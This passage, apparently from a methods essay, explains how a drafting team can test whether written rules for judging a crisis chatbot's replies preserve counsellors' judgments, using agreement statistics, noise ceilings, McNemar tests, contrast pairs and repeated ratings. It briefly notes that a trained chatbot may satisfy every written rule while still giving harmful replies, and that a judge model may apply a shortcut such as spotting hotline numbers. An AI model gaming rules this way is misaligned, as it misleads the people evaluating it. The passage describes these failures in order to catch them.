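The model judges often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, depending on the pair, and their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as a breach of the rule on factual accuracy, while o3 marked no breach because everything in the curriculum was true. Both readings of the rule are reasonable, and only whoever wrote it can say which should apply.

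These scenarios deliberately set values against each other, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The models and the Model Spec have also changed since. But conflicts between values are common in crisis counselling. "Respect the user's wishes" and "Check whether the user is safe" would make a good test pair, and the team could generate dozens of conversations in which a chatbot can't do both.

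### Reading rules as a lawyer would

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed some of the methods courts use to apply unclear rules consistently. They turned 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution into rules and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85 percent.

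They measured the size of each split by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges who give each verdict. If all five agree, D is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two possible verdicts.

The rules were unusually hard to apply. Under one rule, a reply had to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", which is difficult to judge if the reply is a soup recipe. The original principle was easier to apply because it only required choosing which of two replies did this more. Cisco's detailed guidelines for narrow categories produced far less disagreement, so high disagreement is not inevitable, but a one-sentence principle makes it more likely.

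He and colleagues then told the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. These included a narrow reading that stays close to the words and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, naming a strategy usually made the judges more consistent, but the effect varied a great deal. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

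The choice between a narrow and a broad reading could matter as much as the wording for the counsellors' rule about a desperate person who "has just given away something precious". The rule covers a man who has written farewell letters to his friends only if the model reads it broadly, as applying to other signs that a person may have decided to die. The five models leaned towards broad readings by default, though not for every rule. If the counsellors want a broad reading, they should ask for one and explain the rule's purpose.

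However, telling every model to read narrowly might remove their disagreement about the letters by making them all miss the danger. He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement, and this carries the same risk if nobody checks the new wording against the community's verdicts.

The comparison with law also helps explain why unclear rules survive voting. Lawmakers can agree on a vague statute because each reads it the way they prefer. A drafting team that keeps softening a sentence until nine of the twelve counsellors accept it may be getting agreement in the same way without noticing. Legislatures usually leave records of their debates, which judges can consult, but He et al. point out that Collective Constitutional AI left no comparable record for the model.

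### What each method tends to drop

A careful team can avoid many of the losses in the table. Change over time needs special attention. If the counsellors' standard has changed since they judged the held-out replies, an outdated rule will still score well against their outdated verdicts.

| Method | Conditions | Weights between rules | Minority views | Context | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
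| Delphi rounds | Lost when panellists give scores without reasons | Missing, since support for a rule doesn't measure how serious a breach is | Dropped below the threshold unless the team publishes them | Panellists often rate statements without seeing cases | The last round fixes the result |
| Deliberation | Often raised in discussion, then lost when drafters merge rules | Often unresolved when two values conflict | Weakened by status and pressure to conform | Absent members don't know what the group meant | Discussion can change the norm and make earlier verdicts out of date |
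| Collective constitutions | Cut during merging and rewriting | Usually missing | Excluded when selection favours consensus | Little record of what participants meant | Old wording stays until somebody reopens the vote |
| Annotation guidelines | Kept best, in exclusions and rulings | Partly stated, but rules still conflict | Replaced by one official label | Limited to what the labeller can see | Rulings update the text, but old labels may remain |
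| Decided cases | Present in the examples but not stated | Visible only in cases where rules conflict | Lost if the file keeps only the majority verdict | Lost if the file omits the history of the conversation | Old verdicts keep their influence until the community reviews them |

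## How to test whether the written rules have lost something

Twelve counsellors and a drafting team can check for most of these losses themselves, using the seven tests below. In the table, "reader" means a language model or an outsider who has never worked on a hotline.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors judge held-out replies without seeing the rules | How far they agree before the rules influence them | Mistakes they all make |
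| A reader with only the rules judges the same replies | Verdicts the rules fail to reproduce | Whether the rules or the reader caused a mismatch |
| The same model judges them from past cases instead | Information in the verdicts that the rules leave out | Patterns that the past cases are too few to show |
| Counsellors and the reader judge pairs of cases that differ in one feature | Features the rules ignore or overuse | Features nobody thought to vary |
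| Several readers apply the same rules | Wording that leaves the verdict open | Misreadings that all the readers share |
| Counsellors judge the trained model's replies without seeing the rules | Harm that training failed to remove or introduced | Rare harms, and which step caused the harm |
| Counsellors judge some replies again months later | Careless verdicts and changes in their standard | Mistakes they repeat |

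Each counsellor gives 270 verdicts: 100 on held-out replies, 40 on the 20 pairs, 100 on replies from the chatbot before and after training, and 30 repeats. At a minute each, that takes four and a half hours.

The team should pick the held-out replies at random, because a set of unusually hard cases would make the rules look worse than they are in ordinary use. Each round of revision needs fresh replies, as in the guideline cycle.

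The test also needs a control in which the model judges the same replies without the rules. A capable model's training already covers a good deal about suicide prevention, so it might match the counsellors on 74 of the 100 replies without them. If it matches on 78 with the rules, they have raised agreement by only four points.

### The noise ceiling

A score of 78 is hard to interpret until the team knows what score is possible. As Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out, individual annotators also disagree with the majority, so even a human would not score perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with a panel that can be expected, given how far its members agree with each other. The team can get a first estimate by leaving out one counsellor at a time:

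1. Set aside one counsellor's verdicts and find the majority verdict of the other eleven on each reply.
2. Count how often the left-out counsellor matches that majority.
3. Count how often the reader of the rules matches it.
4. Do the same for every other counsellor, and average each count.

If a counsellor left out of the panel agrees with the panel on 80 percent of replies, and a reader using the written rules agrees with it on 78 percent, the rules show little loss, because the reader does almost as well as another counsellor would. A team that compared 78 percent with 100 percent would wrongly conclude that the rules fail on more than a fifth of replies.

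Each counsellor has to be left out because her own vote would otherwise help set the standard she is judged by. On a panel of three, whenever the other two disagree, her vote decides the majority and she matches it automatically. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which describes software for comparing brain recordings with computer models, scores a model by its average match with each individual. It calculates the ceiling on that score both ways, treating the figure that leaves the person out as a lower bound and the figure that includes the person as an upper bound.

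The panel's majority is a different target, and a reader can match it more than 80 percent of the time. Suppose the counsellors share one standard, but each independently makes mistakes in applying it to a fifth of the replies. The majority of eleven will still follow the standard about 99 percent of the time. A perfect set of rules would therefore score about 99, while a left-out counsellor would score about 79, and rules that scored 78 would have lost a lot. Now suppose the counsellors are unanimous on 60 replies, and each verdict on the other 40 is equally likely to go either way. A left-out counsellor would again score about 80, but no rules could reliably do better. The team can use the votes to tell which situation it is in, because counsellors making independent mistakes would be unanimous on only about 7 of the 100 replies.

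Reaching a low ceiling proves little. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a model close to the ceiling can't be statistically rejected, but more data might reveal its faults. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where chance-corrected agreement among the humans is at least 0.2. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the three psychiatrists' chance-corrected agreement on one factor was −0.203, so a reader that matched them as well as they matched one another on that factor would show hardly anything.

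Two published tests use this kind of comparison to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the others on each case. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after adjusting for the higher cost of human work. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

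Omar and colleagues designed their test for projects where different people judge different cases. It repeatedly draws small panels of human verdicts, replaces one verdict per case with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. The default setting allows disagreement to rise by 10 percent. If the humans' agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by 0.06, to 0.34. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed 95 times even with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues also suggest testing each group separately, because a model can pass while misrepresenting a minority. The team could do this for the counsellors who want a safety check for anyone recently desperate, although the result would be very rough with a group of four.

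### Comparing the rules with past cases

Suppose the team revises the rules and collects 100 new replies. A model given only the counsellors' past verdicts correctly predicts their majority verdict on 85 of the replies, and the same model given only the rules does so on 78.

| | Rules: right | Rules: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past verdicts: right | 73 | 12 | 85 |
| Past verdicts: wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
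| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The gap is 7 points, but it could be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which uses only the 17 replies that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ = 0.143

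Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the result is well short of significance at the conventional 0.05 level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. That gives 0.096 here, so the conclusion doesn't change. The mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in 9,595 scenarios where the two methods were equally good.

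A p-value of 0.14 is not evidence that the rules have lost nothing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the true loss could be zero or twice what the team saw. The same proportions on 400 replies would give a split of 48 to 20, an exact p-value of about 0.0009 and an interval of about 3 to 11 points, which would be decisive evidence of a loss.

The rules could also do better than the verdicts. In the study of preferences by Spangher and colleagues, most of the stated criteria came from the same data as the verdicts, and text derived from data can't contain more information than the data. But the counsellors write from years of experience, so their rules may cover dangers that never came up in 200 past cases.

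### Why small tests miss losses

If the true rates were 12 and 5 percent, a test on 100 replies would detect the difference at most about 40 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take around 270 replies. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that typical language model studies using human ratings are also too small to detect small differences between models.

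Small tests also exaggerate the losses they find. If the methods differ on 17 replies, the exact p-value falls below 0.05 only when the split is 13 to 4 or wider, a gap of at least 9 points. If the true gap were 7 points, a team would either find nothing significant or report a gap that was too large.

Having few experts makes this worse because their majority verdict is less reliable. If each expert independently misjudges a fifth of the replies, the majority verdict is wrong about 1 percent of the time with eleven experts, 6 percent with five and 10 percent with three. These errors shrink the measured difference between two methods, so with three experts a real gap of 10 points would look like about 8. It's also hard to generalise from a few people to the rest of their community. The *Toolbox* does so by default only when it has data from at least 12 people.

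The team can save a lot of work by running both methods before anyone judges the replies. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one method is right whenever their predictions differ. The team could run both on 400 new replies and send the counsellors only the 68 or so on which the predictions differ, mixed with some others so that the counsellors don't assume every reply is contentious. This would show which method is better, but not how accurate either one is. The 400 replies also have to be distinct, since four versions each of 100 replies would provide much less information.

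### Pairs of cases that differ in one feature

Perhaps only three of 100 random replies will welcome a sudden calm, so a useless rule about it would lower the score by at most three points. Pairs of cases can test such a rule directly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes how experts make small edits to a test case that change the correct answer, then check whether the model's answer changes too. For example, the team could add a sentence to the message from the woman with the dog, saying that her new flat doesn't allow pets. If the counsellors call the chatbot's reply harmful without the sentence and acceptable with it, a reader of the rules should reach the same two judgments.

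The team should count a pair as correct only if the reader gets both versions right. A reader that ignores why the woman gave up her dog will give both versions the same verdict, so it will get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. The team also needs edits that leave the counsellors' verdict unchanged, such as replacing the dog with a cat. Otherwise a reader that changed its verdict after every edit would get a perfect score.

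The counsellors should see the two versions on different days, mixed in with other replies. If they saw them side by side, the extra sentence would stand out and might seem more important than it does in a real conversation.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) warn in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* that pairs can produce false positives, where a model appears to have a fault that doesn't affect its ordinary behaviour. They recommend testing only well-motivated hypotheses and, for machine translation, building pairs from machine-written text. The drafting team should likewise edit replies the chatbot actually produced, and vary features that a counsellor has named or that divided the panel. The test covers only the edits that somebody thought of, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out other losses.

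### Several readers of one text

If two models and an outsider apply the rules to the same replies, their disagreements show where the wording allows more than one verdict, but not which of them is wrong. Clifford and colleagues ask separately whether a principle applies to a case and what follows if it does, and the team should do the same. If readers disagree about whether a man who "feels lighter" is calm, the rule needs a better definition of calm. If they agree that he is calm but disagree about whether "How are you sleeping?" counts as asking about safety, the rule needs examples of acceptable questions.

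A reader can also apply a shortcut in place of the rule. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, describe a test that can help to expose this:

1. A model labels a set of texts according to a written rule.
2. A second model sees the texts and labels, but not the rule, and writes a rule that would explain the labels.
3. The first model applies the new rule to other texts, and the researchers measure how well the labels match those from the original rule.

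The counsellors could read the reconstructed rule. If it is "Replies that don't mention a hotline are harmful", the first model has probably been detecting hotline numbers rather than danger. A high match alone wouldn't reveal this, because a shortcut such as "longer than average" is easy to reconstruct. A low match can also result from the models' limitations. The researchers tested about 1,200 concepts, and people agreed with one another at least moderately well on 76 percent of those that the models seemed unable to convey.

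### Judging the trained model

The held-out replies come from the chatbot as it was before training on the rules. Afterwards it may write replies that satisfy every rule but that a counsellor would still call harmful. The counsellors should therefore judge replies from before and after training, in random order, without knowing which are which or having the rules in front of them. A reader of the rules then judges the same replies, which helps to locate the problem:

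| Counsellors | Reader of the rules | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Acceptable | The rules miss something, or the reader misapplied them |
| Harmful | Harmful | The rules cover the problem, but training didn't fix it |
| Acceptable | Harmful | The rules are too strict, or the reader misapplied them |

Some of the test conversations should have nothing to do with a crisis. Otherwise, a chatbot that asks every user about suicide could do well on the test.

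A clean result doesn't rule out rare harms. If the counsellors find nothing harmful in 100 replies from the trained model, the true rate of harmful replies could still be 3 percent, because a model with that rate would produce 100 acceptable replies in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, a million similar conversations would produce 30,000 harmful replies.

### Repeating the test after some months

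Researchers often measure whether annotators agree with one another, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) found in a systematic review that they rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves over time. If a counsellor reverses her verdict on 10 of 100 replies when she judges them again, no set of rules could match her two sets of verdicts more than 95 percent of the time on average.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some people took fewer factors into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to change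 at random. The researchers argue that a model should follow genuine changes of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention.

Having counsellors judge the same replies again, both within a session and months later, can help to distinguish inconsistency from a change in their standard. Suppose each of the twelve counsellors judges 30 replies twice in one day and again six months later. If they reverse 29 of the 360 verdicts (8 percent) within the day and a similar number after six months, their standard has probably not changed. If they reverse 72 (20 percent) after six months, it may well have changed, especially if most of the reversals are in the same direction.

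The counsellors shouldn't notice the repeats. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of kidney choices, swapped the two patients' positions and reordered their features each time. The team could change names and other incidental details, although counsellors will probably still recognise a memorable case, such as the woman with the dog.

The team should also ask the counsellors which part of the exchange worried them. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (kappa 0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the labelling scheme. This was one person choosing among seven labels for ancient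 stories, so the figures don't carry over to judgments of harm. But a counsellor could notice the same worrying sentence every time and still vary in whether she calls the reply harmful. The team would then know that she saw the danger but was unsure whether it made the reply harmful.

### Criteria nobody has named

The team can also estimate how many new criteria the counsellors would name if it kept asking. Suppose that, after the team merges criteria that mean the same thing, 3 of the counsellors' last 20 proposals are new. If the process stays the same, about 15 percent of further proposals would also be new.

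This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they haven't yet seen. The classical version uses all the proposals and divides the number of criteria that came up exactly once by the total number of proposals. If 100 proposals contained 40 different criteria, and 15 of those came up only once, the estimate would again be 15 percent. A related formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for how many criteria are missing. If 15 criteria came up once and 14 came up twice:

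missing criteria ≥ (15 × 14) / (2 × (14 + 1)) = 7

These estimates are very imprecise with so few proposals. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a paper on estimating what language models know, describes the Good–Turing estimate as unbiased but with extremely high variance. If 3 out of 20 proposals are new, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent.

These estimates also apply only to the process that produced the proposals. Twelve counsellors from one hotline might run out of new criteria while a former caller could immediately name another. Counsellors who have heard one another's proposals may repeat them, making the list look more complete than it is. A criterion that nobody can put into words will never be proposed, so the estimates can't include it.

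Spangher and colleagues also estimated how important the missing criteria were in their preference tasks, which the 15 percent doesn't measure. They assumed that people and models tend to find the most useful criteria first. If the last round of proposals raised accuracy by 2 points, and each later round adds 15 percent of what the previous round added, the later rounds would together add about 2 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.35 points. When they cut searches short at 30 points and compared this bound with what the searches went on to find, the later gains stayed within it every time. But they allow separately for a rare criterion that is worth much more than expected. The counsellors would need to do the same, because missing a warning sign that appears in one conversation in a thousand would hardly affect accuracy but could lead to a death.

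### What these tests can't settle

None of these tests can show whether the counsellors' verdicts are right. If all twelve share a mistaken belief about what endangers callers, rules that reproduce the mistake will score well. Their experience doesn't rule this out. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Judging a chatbot's reply is a different task, but it also depends partly on recognising who is in danger.

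The tests also can't always show whether a mismatch comes from the text or from the experts. Suppose a reader of the rules calls a reply harmful, but the counsellors vote seven to five that it is acceptable. Six months later, they vote seven to five that it is harmful. The team can use how often the panel reverses itself to estimate roughly how many mismatches come from inconsistency, but not to identify which ones. It could show the counsellors the rule and ask whether they stand by their verdict. But if they change it, the rule may have reminded them of their own standard or persuaded them to adopt a new one.

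Rules that depart from the experts' verdicts can be an improvement. A simple formula fitted to an expert's judgments is often more accurate than the expert, because it gives each fact the same weight every time. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed research comparing experts' judgments with such formulas and with known outcomes, across 259 tasks from 78 papers. In those studies, researchers could use an outcome such as a patient's recovery to check whether the expert or the formula was right. Unless the hotline knows what happened to its callers, the drafting team can't tell whether rules that differ from the counsellors' verdicts have lost part of the counsellors' judgment or only corrected their lapses.
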